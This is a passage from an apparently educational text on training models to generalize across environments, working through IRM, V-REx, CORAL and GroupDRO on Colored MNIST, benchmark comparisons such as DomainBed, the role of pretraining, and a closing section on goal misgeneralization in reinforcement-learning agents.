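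Making a network rotation-invariant is a mistake if rotating an input can change its correct label. A rotated test set with the original labels cannot reveal this mistake, because an invariant network scores the same on it as on the unrotated set. People who know the task need to label some rotated inputs without seeing the originals, to check whether the labels change. If invariance is wrong for the task, the network's errors will also concentrate on pairs of classes that look like rotated versions of each other, such as 6 and 9.

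## How to train across several environments

Training across environments relies on a record of which environment each example came from, and on the assumption that the right features predict the label in the same way in every environment. Building rotation invariance into a network instead requires knowing in advance that rotation is irrelevant.

### Invariant causal prediction

The approach began in statistics as a way to find causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the idea that a causal model generally predicts as well as before when someone intervenes on the inputs or changes the conditions, but a non-causal model can be badly wrong. The method collects all the models whose accuracy stays the same across several experimental settings. The causal model is very likely to be one of them, so a variable that appears in every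 collected model is probably a cause.

In practice, the statistician tries every subset of the input variables. For each subset, they fit a separate regression in each environment and check whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in all environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1).$$

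In one training environment $\sigma^2=10$, and in the other $\sigma^2=20$. The table shows the best regression for each subset.

| Inputs used | Coefficients when $\sigma^2=10$ | Coefficients when $\sigma^2=20$ | Error variance in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 and 40 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

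ERM uses mostly $X_2$, because this makes the error much smaller. But if something fixes $X_2$ at one million in a new environment, the rule in the last row, fitted at $\sigma^2=10$, predicts that $Y$ is about 909,000, while the rule based on $X_1$ works as before.

Only the coefficient of $X_1$ is the same in both environments. The error variance with $X_1$ as the predictor still doubles, because the noise in $Y$ doubles, so a test for equal error distributions rejects $X_1$. With enough data, it rejects all four subsets. Arjovsky and colleagues name this as one limit of invariant causal prediction. Another limit is that the number of subsets doubles with every added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. The method also needs variables that could be causes, which single pixels usually are not.

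### Four training objectives

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns features instead of selecting variables. A function $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ as the average loss in environment $e$, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

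The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best one for these features in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this holds when examples with the same feature values have the same average label across environments. The noise around that average may differ, so $X_1$ in the example above satisfies the constraint.

This problem is hard to solve because every candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier in each environment. Comparing these classifiers directly also works badly. If a network multiplies $X_2$ by 0.01, the best coefficient for the scaled feature rises from 0.91 to 91 to compensate. The measured difference between classifiers therefore grows as the network comes closer to ignoring $X_2$, then suddenly drops to zero when it ignores $X_2$ completely.

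The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and lets the network $f$ do all the work. Its penalty measures whether multiplying the network's output by a slightly different number would lower the loss in any environment. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, write IRMv1 and two other methods in a common form, as the average loss over $k$ environments plus a penalty:

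$$\min_f\ \frac1k\sum_e R^e(f)+\lambda P(f).$$

For IRMv1, the penalty is

$$P_{\text{IRMv1}}=\frac1k\sum_e\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2 .$$

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear models this derivative is zero in every environment exactly when some choice of features satisfies the IRM constraint. A model that always outputs zero also has no penalty, and only the loss term rules it out. The problem isn't convex, so the result can depend on where training starts. With small random batches, the square of one noisy derivative is too large on average, so the researchers multiply the derivatives from two separate batches.

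V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, penalizes differences in the loss itself:

$$P_{\text{V-REx}}=\mathrm{Var}_e\big[R^e(f)\big].$$

This requirement is stricter than IRM's. In the regression example, the rule based on $X_1$ has a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx penalizes this causal rule even though its coefficient is the same in both.

CORAL, or correlation alignment, compares the network's internal features $F$ without using the labels. It penalizes differences in their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly features vary together:

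$$P_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{e\neq e'}\big\|\mathrm{Cov}(F(X^e))-\mathrm{Cov}(F(X^{e'}))\big\|_F^2 .$$

Here the squared norm adds up the squared differences between all entries of the two covariance matrices.

GroupDRO, or group distributionally robust optimization, holds nothing constant. It makes the worst environment as good as possible:

$$\min_f\max_e R^e(f).$$

The environment with the highest risk $R^e(f)$ can change during training, so developers often replace the maximum with the smooth function $\frac1t\log\big(\frac1k\sum_e e^{tR^e(f)}\big)$. This is never more than $(\log k)/t$ below the true maximum, or 0.07 for two environments and $t=10$.

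### Colored MNIST by hand

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test IRM. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then switched 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label at a different rate in each environment. The percentages are the same as for the foggy photographs, with digit shape replacing the object's outline and colour replacing the background.

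| | Training environment A | Training environment B | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape gives the correct label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour gives the correct label | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Best log-odds for shape | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Best log-odds for colour | 2.20 | 1.39 | −2.20 |

If a feature is right with probability $p$, a model's confidence in it, expressed as log-odds, should be $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For colour, this is $\ln 9=2.20$ in environment A and $\ln 4=1.39$ in environment B. No single value is best in both, so colour violates the IRM constraint. For shape, the value is $\ln 3=1.10$ in both environments, so shape satisfies the constraint.

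Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled training data, so its best log-odds are 1.73. With unlimited data, ERM would use both features, adding or subtracting 1.10 for shape and 1.73 for colour. The model would therefore follow colour whenever the two disagree, and would be right on only 10% of the test images.

To see what the other objectives do, take a choice between only two rules. One uses shape with log-odds of 1.10, and the other uses colour with log-odds of 1.73. For a rule with log-odds $a$, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is

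$$a\,\big(\text{stated probability}-\text{actual accuracy}\big).$$

The colour rule assigns a probability of 85% to each of its answers. The derivative is therefore $1.73\times(0.85-0.90)=-0.087$ in environment A and $1.73\times(0.85-0.80)=0.087$ in B. The penalty is the average of the squared derivatives, 0.0075. The shape rule assigns 75% and is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

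| Objective | Quantity | Shape rule | Colour rule | Rule selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average loss | 0.562 | 0.423 | Colour |
| IRMv1 | Penalty | 0 | 0.0075 | Shape, if $\lambda$ is above 18.6 |
| V-REx | Variance of the losses | 0 | 0.0075 | Shape, if $\lambda$ is above 18.6 |
| GroupDRO | Worst training error | 25% | 20% | Colour |
| CORAL | Difference in covariance | 0 | 0 | Colour |

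The value 18.6 is the difference between the average losses, divided by the penalty. With $\lambda=10$, IRMv1 still selects the colour rule, so a developer could get the wrong model even with the right objective and environments. V-REx gives the same result here because the variance of the colour rule's losses, 0.336 and 0.509, happens to equal the IRMv1 penalty.

GroupDRO selects colour because colour's error is at most 20% in the training environments, compared with 25% for shape. Reweighting the two environments would not help, because colour matches the label 80% to 90% of the time in any mixture of them, while shape matches it 75% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the solution of a worst-case objective is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses. The solution therefore works for mixtures of the training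 environments but does not extrapolate beyond them.

CORAL does not penalise a network that keeps only colour. Each colour makes up half of the images in both environments, so if red and green are coded as +1 and −1, the variance of colour is 1 in both. The same is true of shape, so a network that keeps only shape has no penalty either. A network that keeps both features has a penalty of 0.02, because their covariance is 0.4 in environment A and 0.3 in B. Matching features separately within each class would reject colour in this dataset, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this would fail if the mix of digits also changed between environments.

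The scores they published in 2019, averaged over ten runs, follow this pattern.

| Model | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is higher than the 85% that colour and shape allow, so the network had probably memorized some of the switched labels. IRM recovered most of the lost accuracy without requiring developers to identify colour as the problem. Removing the colour worked better, but requires knowing this in advance. The IRM network was not fully invariant, because the relation between output and label still differed between environments for its most confident answers. The researchers attribute this to the small number of such examples.

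### What has to vary and what has to stay the same

If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments, the best log-odds for predicting the label from colour would be 1.73 in both. All the penalties would then be zero, and training with any of the objectives would produce a classifier that relies on colour. Splitting one dataset at random has the same effect, because both halves follow the same distribution.

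Suppose instead that annotators in environment B make more mistakes, so that shape is right only 70% of the time. Its best log-odds there fall from 1.10 to 0.85, and IRM penalizes shape as well. The penalty is much smaller than for colour, about 0.0006, but with a very large $\lambda$ it could still push the network towards an output that carries no information about the label. Extra noise did not have this effect in the regression example because it left the average of $Y$ for a given $X_1$ unchanged, whereas switching labels changes that average.

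A large network can also make the penalties useless by memorizing the training data. If it predicts every training label with near certainty, the loss is close to zero in every environment, and so are the variance of the losses and the IRMv1 derivatives, whichever features the network uses. Developers who train large networks should therefore check whether the penalty still has an effect late in training.

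Networks that are too simple may be unable to represent a useful invariant rule. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example $Y=X^2$, where $X$ is centred on zero and its spread differs between environments. The only invariant linear rule always predicts zero, even though $X$ determines $Y$ completely. They suggest lowering the penalty in such cases, using cross-validation, and falling back on ERM.

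The appropriate objective depends on how the deployed data will differ from the training data. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) recommends a worst-case objective such as GroupDRO when the environments are subpopulations whose proportions may change. An invariance objective fits when the environments differ in incidental correlations but share the same causal rule. If the environments are arbitrary parts of a dataset, unrelated to the expected shift, either kind of objective may protect against the wrong shift.

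A plot can show whether an existing model depends on a feature whose link to the label varies between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues group examples by the model's output and plot how often the label is positive in each group, with one curve per environment. For the colour rule, an output of 1.73 corresponds to a positive label 90% of the time in environment A and 80% in B. If the curves coincide, these environments give no evidence of an unstable feature, but there may still be one whose link to the label is equally strong in both.

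### How many environments are enough

Two environments are enough for Colored MNIST because there is only one spurious feature. With more, their changes can cancel out.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and two spurious features each have variance 1 within a class. Their means are $(1,\,0.5)$ times the label in environment A and $(0.5,\,1)$ times the label in environment B. Used alone, each feature is 84% accurate in one environment and 69% in the other, so IRM can reject both. But their sum has a mean of 1.5 times the label in both environments. Its accuracy is 86% and its best coefficient is 1.5 in each, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. If both features' correlations with the label reverse in the test data, the sum's accuracy falls to 14%.

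A third environment with means $(1,\,1)$ solves this problem. In that environment, the best coefficient for the sum is 2 instead of 1.5, and no other combination of the two features is stable across all three environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove the general result in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the label determines two sets of normally distributed features. Within each class, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the means and variances of the $d_e$ environmental features can change between environments. The input is a function of all these features, and the researchers assume unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

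If the input is a linear function of the features and $E>d_e$, then, apart from degenerate cases, any linear model that satisfies the IRM constraint and makes real use of its features depends only on the invariant ones. If $E\le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some model satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant model, so the optimal solution to the IRM problem is not the best invariant model. A solution that uses only environmental features can even be more accurate than the best invariant model in every training environment where those features are informative enough. The same arguments apply to V-REx and similar penalties.

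Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier given roughly $d-r+d/r$ as a sufficient number of environments for linear regression, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the number of dimensions that the learned features keep. With 10 invariant features, 100 environmental features and no other input dimensions, this gives 111 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition gives 101, and they show that fewer are not enough. The difference is much larger for images, because the earlier formula counts every pixel as an input dimension. Most datasets cover only a handful of hospitals or cameras, far fewer than either condition requires.

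Without the assumption of linearity, more environments may not help at all. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only invariant features inside a ball around each training environment's mean. Everywhere else, it uses all the features, as ERM would. In high dimensions, nearly all training examples fall inside these balls, so the model looks invariant and has almost no penalty.

With environmental variances of 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

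$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e\,\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right),$$

where a larger $\epsilon>1$ means larger balls. For 100 environmental features and $\epsilon=2$, this is about 4 examples in a million. Telling this model apart from a truly invariant one would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d_e$. On a test environment far enough from all the training ones, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the model does what ERM would do. If the environmental links reverse strongly enough, its error can exceed 97%.

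The theorem shows that the IRM penalty cannot exclude such a model, but it does not show that training will find it. The model has a contrived shape, and IRM did generalize on Colored MNIST. Still, the result means that IRM has no general guarantee for neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered all possible environments, ERM should work about as well as IRM.

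Their analysis allows the new environment to be almost anything. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, get more encouraging results by assuming that training and test domains are drawn at random from the same collection, such as the hospitals in one country. They also assume that some rule in the model class has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain. They want to find a rule whose error is at most $\tau$ in nearly all domains, including unseen ones.

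Their method chooses the rule with the lowest worst error over the training domains, which is the principle behind GroupDRO. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and provided the error estimates are accurate enough, the share of domains in which this rule misses the target is at most of the order

$$\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training domains. The number $d$ is the domain shattering dimension. It is the size of the largest set of domains for which the model class can produce every pattern of success and failure, where success means an error below $\tau-\alpha$ and failure an error above $\tau$. Two domains have four such patterns, so a choice between only a shape rule and a colour rule has a dimension of at most 1.

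Dwork and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$ for a slightly larger collection of domains and a somewhat stricter error target. Apart from the logarithmic factor, the number of domains in the upper bound can't be reduced much. A developer can't calculate an exact number because the constants are hidden, but halving the share of failures takes roughly twice as many domains.

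The dimension is at most on the order of $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, which measures how many different classifications a model class can produce. For a large neural network, this bound is too large to be useful. But the dimension is 1 if all the domains are similar enough for the model class. The number of examples needed per domain grows with $(v+\log(n/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error in the error estimates, so halving that margin takes four times as many examples.

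In Colored MNIST, the rule that the worst-case method selects depends on which domains are sampled. Suppose that the colours are reversed in one domain out of ten, as in the test environment, and that the other nine resemble the training environments. A random sample of 22 domains then has a 90% chance of including at least one reversed domain. If it does, the colour rule's worst error is 90%, so the worst-case method selects shape. ERM would still typically select colour, because colour is right 77.5% of the time on average and shape only 75%. If the sample contains no reversed domain, the worst-case method selects colour too, however many images each domain contains.

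### Choosing the environments

Good environments usually come from how people collected the data, such as the hospital, camera, place, period or experimental condition. Developers should prefer the division whose environments differ in the way that most resembles the expected change. If a hospital plans to replace its scanners, dividing the data by scanner model is more useful than dividing it by month.

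Dividing the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the relation that training should preserve. In an extreme case, a developer might put all the Colored MNIST images whose label matches their shape in one environment and the rest in another. Shape would then predict the label perfectly in the first environment and always be wrong in the second, while colour would be right 85% of the time in both, so IRM would keep colour and discard shape. This can also happen less visibly when developers divide the data by something that depends on the label, such as the treatment a patient received.

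How the data is divided matters just as much for GroupDRO, which selected colour earlier because most images in both environments had matching colours. Developers who know each image's colour can form one group in which colour matches the label and another in which it does not. The colour rule is then wrong on every image in the second group, while the shape rule has an error of 25% in both, so GroupDRO selects shape. This requires someone to name and label the spurious feature, which training across environments was supposed to avoid.

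Zhao lists other limits of GroupDRO. It can't protect a group that is missing from the training data. Broad groups can hide failures within them. The error in a very small group is hard to estimate, so the network may overfit to that group.

### When nobody recorded the environments

Matymov and colleagues describe the problem as circular because developers need environments to find out which correlations are spurious, but they need to know which ones are spurious to define good environments.

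One way around this is to train a reference model by a method that favours easy features, then divide the data according to which examples it classifies correctly. If the reference model learns colour, the resulting environments are ideal, because colour always matches the label in one and never in the other, while shape matches the label 75% of the time in both. But if it learns shape, this produces the harmful division described above, and an invariance method will keep colour.

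The approach therefore assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the right one. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this is often true, but one can't confirm it from a pooled dataset. The reference model must also stop learning before it memorizes every label, because the approach uses the model's mistakes to divide the data.

Matymov and colleagues create environments instead of looking for them in the data. Their method, UAED, uses a set of transformations, such as recolouring the digits so that colour matches the label at a chosen rate. It learns a probability distribution over these transformations while it trains the classifier, alternating between the two at each step. An extra term keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting distribution. Without this term, training can settle on a narrow set of environments. Removing it lowered accuracy on Colored MNIST from 72.3%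 to 67.5%. UAED can be combined with IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO or CORAL.

| Training on Colored MNIST | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|
| IRM, colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time | 66.8% |
| IRM, colour matches the label 80% and 20% of the time | 72.2% |
| IRM with learned environments | 72.3% |

The learned environments did no better than the hand-chosen pair in the middle row. In that pair, colour matches the label half the time on average, so it doesn't help predict the label in the pooled data, and even ERM should select shape. Once developers can produce such environments, the choice of objective matters much less.

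UAED also needs a lot of task knowledge. Someone has to supply the transformations, and a program that changes how often colour matches the label already contains the information that colour is irrelevant. In a second experiment, on rotated digits, the worst accuracy over five angles rose from 65.8% with ordinary IRM to 94.2% with UAED. But ordinary IRM trained on only two of the angles, while UAED's learned distribution covered all five, so much of the gain may come from rotation augmentation.

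Matymov and colleagues also prove a bound on the error under a new mixture of environments. The bound rises by $\sqrt{\rho/2}$, where $\rho$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new mixture and the learned one. A small change of $\rho=0.02$ adds 10 percentage points. If the learned mixture gives five rotations equal weight and the deployed images all have the same one of these rotations, $\rho=\ln 5=1.61$ and the bound rises by 90 points. The bound therefore guarantees little for a single new environment, even one used in training.

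## How multi-environment training performs on unseen domains

On Colored MNIST, the environments differ in the way IRM requires. Developers also need to know whether the special training objectives help on ordinary data from several sources, where nobody has deliberately made one feature unstable.

### The DomainBed comparison

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to compare ERM with eight other methods, including IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL. Two of their seven datasets consisted of coloured or rotated digits, and the other five of photographs and drawings from different sources. They held out each environment in turn and trained on the rest. On each dataset, all methods used the same type of network and the same data augmentation, and they tried 20 random choices of settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total. The table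 shows average accuracy in the held-out environments.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL | Best of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 63.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Test-environment validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.1% | 69.4% (MMD) |

MMD resembles CORAL but compares the whole distribution of the features, not just their means and covariances. No method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. The selection rule mattered more, changing ERM's average by up to 5.1 points.

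On four datasets, this version of ERM also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on OfficeHome. They suspect that the improvement came from the larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. Earlier papers may therefore have compared their new methods with a weak version of ERM. The published methods might also improve with the same techniques, but the eight that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested under equal conditions did not clearly outperform ERM.

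The training objective made a large difference only on Colored MNIST, where the two usual training environments and the reversed test environment were each held out in turn. With training-environment validation, ERM averaged 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. With test-environment validation, ERM averaged 58.5% and IRM 70.2%, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. Some IRM runs had evidently learned to use shape, but validation on the training environments tended to select runs that used colour. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% even with test-environment validation, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

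Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in those six datasets, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the label. This leaves few unstable links for an objective to detect. The audit by Salaudeen and colleagues also showed that few popular datasets reverse a spurious link. DomainBed is therefore good evidence that these objectives help little with a new artistic style or camera, but weak evidence about reversed spurious links, which only one of its datasets contains.

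### What ERM gains from several environments

ERM used data from the same environments as the other methods, leaving out only the labels that identify each example's environment. The DomainBed results therefore show that using these labels added little, but not whether collecting data from several environments is worthwhile.

Results on Colored MNIST suggest that ERM can succeed or fail depending on which environments it trains on. Colour usually matches the label in two of the three environments, and the third reverses this. When one of the first two is the test environment, the training data includes the reversed one. Colour then matches the label in only 45% to 50% of the pooled training examples, so even ERM should learn shape and reach about 75% accuracy. When the reversed environment is held out, ERM gets only about 10%. The average over the three test environments would be 53%, close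 to the 52.0% that ERM actually scored.

Adding training environments can lower accuracy on unseen domains for methods that compare environments. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of training domains on rotated and coloured digits while keeping the total training budget fixed. With CORAL, accuracy in the unseen domain rose and then fell. At the lowest penalty weight, it peaked at 72.0% and ended at 69.4% with the most domains. With a weight 500 times as large, it fell from 67.7% to 59.8%.

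Nguyen and colleagues explain that each added domain restricts the features further, until the network discards useful features that are not equally stable across domains. The larger drop at higher weights supports this. With a fixed budget, adding domains also leaves fewer examples for each one, which may explain why their own method still lost 1.9 points even though it aligns only selected domains.

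### Reruns in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues also reran ERM, CORAL and Fishr on four DomainBed datasets. Fishr is a newer method that makes the variance of the training gradients similar across environments. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026), Behnam and Wang compared ERM, IRM and V-REx on three datasets. They froze a small pretrained network, ResNet-18, and trained only the layers after it. The table averages each study's results over its datasets.

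| Study | Datasets | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita, DomainNet | 60.4% | 58.7% | – | 60.7% | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same four | 59.8% | – | – | 58.1% | 60.8% |
| Behnam and Wang | PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome | 64.3% | 64.3% | 63.8% | – | – |

Six years after DomainBed, the older objectives still have no clear lead over ERM. On the same four datasets, CORAL went from 0.3 points ahead of ERM to 1.7 points behind, so differences of a point or two between methods, including Fishr's 1.0-point lead, may not hold in another implementation. Replacing ResNet-50 with a small transformer while keeping ERM raised average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered it on Terra Incognita's wildlife camera images.

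Nguyen and colleagues' own method averaged 66.2%, but much of its advantage comes from its network, which combines several small expert networks with a router that weights their contributions. On PACS, the transformer scored 86.2% with ERM. Adding the experts, still with ERM, raised this to 89.1%, and the complete method reached 90.9%. Aligning the features of all domains in the network with experts gave 87.1%, lower than with ERM.

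Behnam and Wang's method chooses among three kinds of invariance during training, and it beat ERM by 2.1 to 4.4 points on the three datasets. They chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the test domain, which favours their method because ERM has no penalty to tune.

The gain vanished when Behnam and Wang fine-tuned the whole network on PACS and tested it on photographs. Over three seeds, their method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They conclude that the network, already trained on ImageNet photographs, was near saturation, so the objective hardly mattered. This test covers only the easiest of the four PACS domains. On sketches, ERM with the frozen network scored only 37.6% and their method 40.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM reached 79.1% on sketches with a larger, fully fine-tuned network, so the choice of network and how much of it to train mattered far more than the objective.

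Their Colored MNIST results also show how fragile IRM is. In the reversed environment, IRM scored 21.3% and ERM 27.2%, with standard deviations above 11 points, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues had reported 66.9% for IRM. Behnam and Wang attribute the failure to IRM enforcing the wrong kind of invariance, which is doubtful because shape satisfies IRM's constraint on this dataset. The penalty may also have been too weak. They list penalty weights from 0.5 to 5, and if these applied to IRM too, they were well below the 18.6 needed in the earlier calculation with a shape rule and a colour rule.

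### Methods for several kinds of input

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (May 2026) compared ERM with eight methods designed for systems that combine several kinds of input, or modalities, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks across six datasets and 95 combinations of training and test domains, and used the same search for settings and the same training-domain validation for every method. The table compares average accuracy after training on several domains with that of a model trained directly on the test domain.

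| Task | Modalities | ERM | Best method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | Video, audio | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | Video, audio | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | Vibration, sound | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | Video, audio, text | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

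Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal and stress that no method is best on every task. MBCD, the best method on the kitchen videos, came last on motor faults, slightly behind ERM. A developer who chose a method by its result on one task could therefore get worse results than ordinary training on another.

Their figures are more favourable to the special methods than this summary suggests. Three of the eight methods had higher accuracy than ERM, averaged over the test domains, in all ten combinations of dataset and modalities with several training domains. MOOSA's lead ranged from 1 to 8 points. But MOOSA works mainly by adding training tasks, such as predicting the features of one modality from another, so its success is little evidence that comparing environments helps. JAT, which trains features from which a second network cannot identify the domain, led by only 0.5 to 4.1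 points.

All methods remained far below the model trained on the test domain. In one of the four motor operating conditions, ERM scored 42.3% and MOOSA 51.1%, while a model trained on that condition scored 99.8%. Adding modalities did not reliably help. Adding optical flow, which records motion between frames, to video and audio lowered ERM's accuracy on the humans, animals and cartoons from 68.9% to 67.9%.

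### The role of pretraining

Most recent methods start from a network pretrained on images from the web, often CLIP. CLIP is trained on captioned images to give an image and its matching text similar embeddings. It can classify an image without further training by choosing the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examined how much of a method's accuracy comes from this starting point. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between each test image and text naming its correct class. They discarded images below 0.15, many of which were mislabeled, and those above 0.4, which often had the class name written in them. They split the rest at 0.21 into poorly matched and well-matched images. The table gives average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets.

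| Method | Well matched | Poorly matched | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| MIRO with averaged weights | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning with ERM made the pretrained model 6 points worse on unseen domains, and CORAL did no better. The two strongest methods, MIRO and CLIPood, improve on ERM mainly by preserving more of what the network learned in pretraining. MIRO preserves information from the original features, and CLIPood averages the original and fine-tuned weights.

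Every method did much worse on the poorly matched images. CLIPood's accuracy fell by 27.6 points, and the older MIRO with averaged weights did about as well as CLIPood on them. Part of the drop occurred because these images are harder, since even a model fine-tuned on data that included the test domain was 15.2 points less accurate on them.

Terra Incognita's wildlife camera images also account for most of the large average gap. On the poorly matched images in this dataset, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the model trained on the test domain scored 83.2%. Without the dataset, the pattern remains, but CLIPood is only 7.6 points behind that model on poorly matched images and 0.4 points behind on well-matched ones.

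A model can still misclassify a test image when its pretraining data contains a similar one. Teterwak and colleagues searched CLIP's pretraining collection for the nearest neighbour of each test image. How well the test image matched its label predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than how similar the neighbour was. Images in which the object took up little of the frame tended to match their labels poorly, perhaps because the rest of the scene dominated the embedding.

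### Test domains in the pretraining data

To measure how much a model benefits from having the test domain in its pretraining data, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on data with a known mix of styles. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort about 200 million images. They set thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the images selected for each style belonged there, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

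| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

All three models recognised natural images about equally well, but the one trained only on natural images was less than half as accurate on renditions. Renditions made up an estimated 8% to 14% of the random web sample, which was enough to more than double accuracy on them. The natural-only model's accuracy on renditions was about 0.4 times the web-trained model's across training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images did not make up for the lack of renditions.

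Removing duplicates of the test images does not solve this problem. An earlier study by some of the same researchers removed the images most similar to the test sets and found that CLIP still generalized well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that the filtered training set still contained at least 11 million renditions.

These experiments support collecting diverse data, but mainly because the data then include the style of the test images. Training on natural images alone transferred somewhat to renditions, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A developer whose images resemble something common on the web can benefit from diverse data, but a high score on sketches is no evidence that the model will handle a kind of image absent from its training data.

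### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The same ambiguity affects reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Only the coin gives a reward. In training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and moving right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

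This failure is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The game automatically generates new levels with varied scenery, but this did not prevent the failure because the coin's position did not vary. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, and higher percentages helped further. No special objective was necessary, because always moving right now earned less reward in training.

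The 2% of levels came from the same distribution as the test levels, so the test domain was no longer unseen. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a stricter test, in which training coins were spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent also collected coins in the rest of the level, where it had never found one in training.

A little variation in the training environments is not always enough for an agent to generalize. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues first kept a piece of cheese in the upper right corner during training, then placed it at random within a growing region around that corner. As the region grew, the agent performed better in tests with the cheese anywhere in the maze, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

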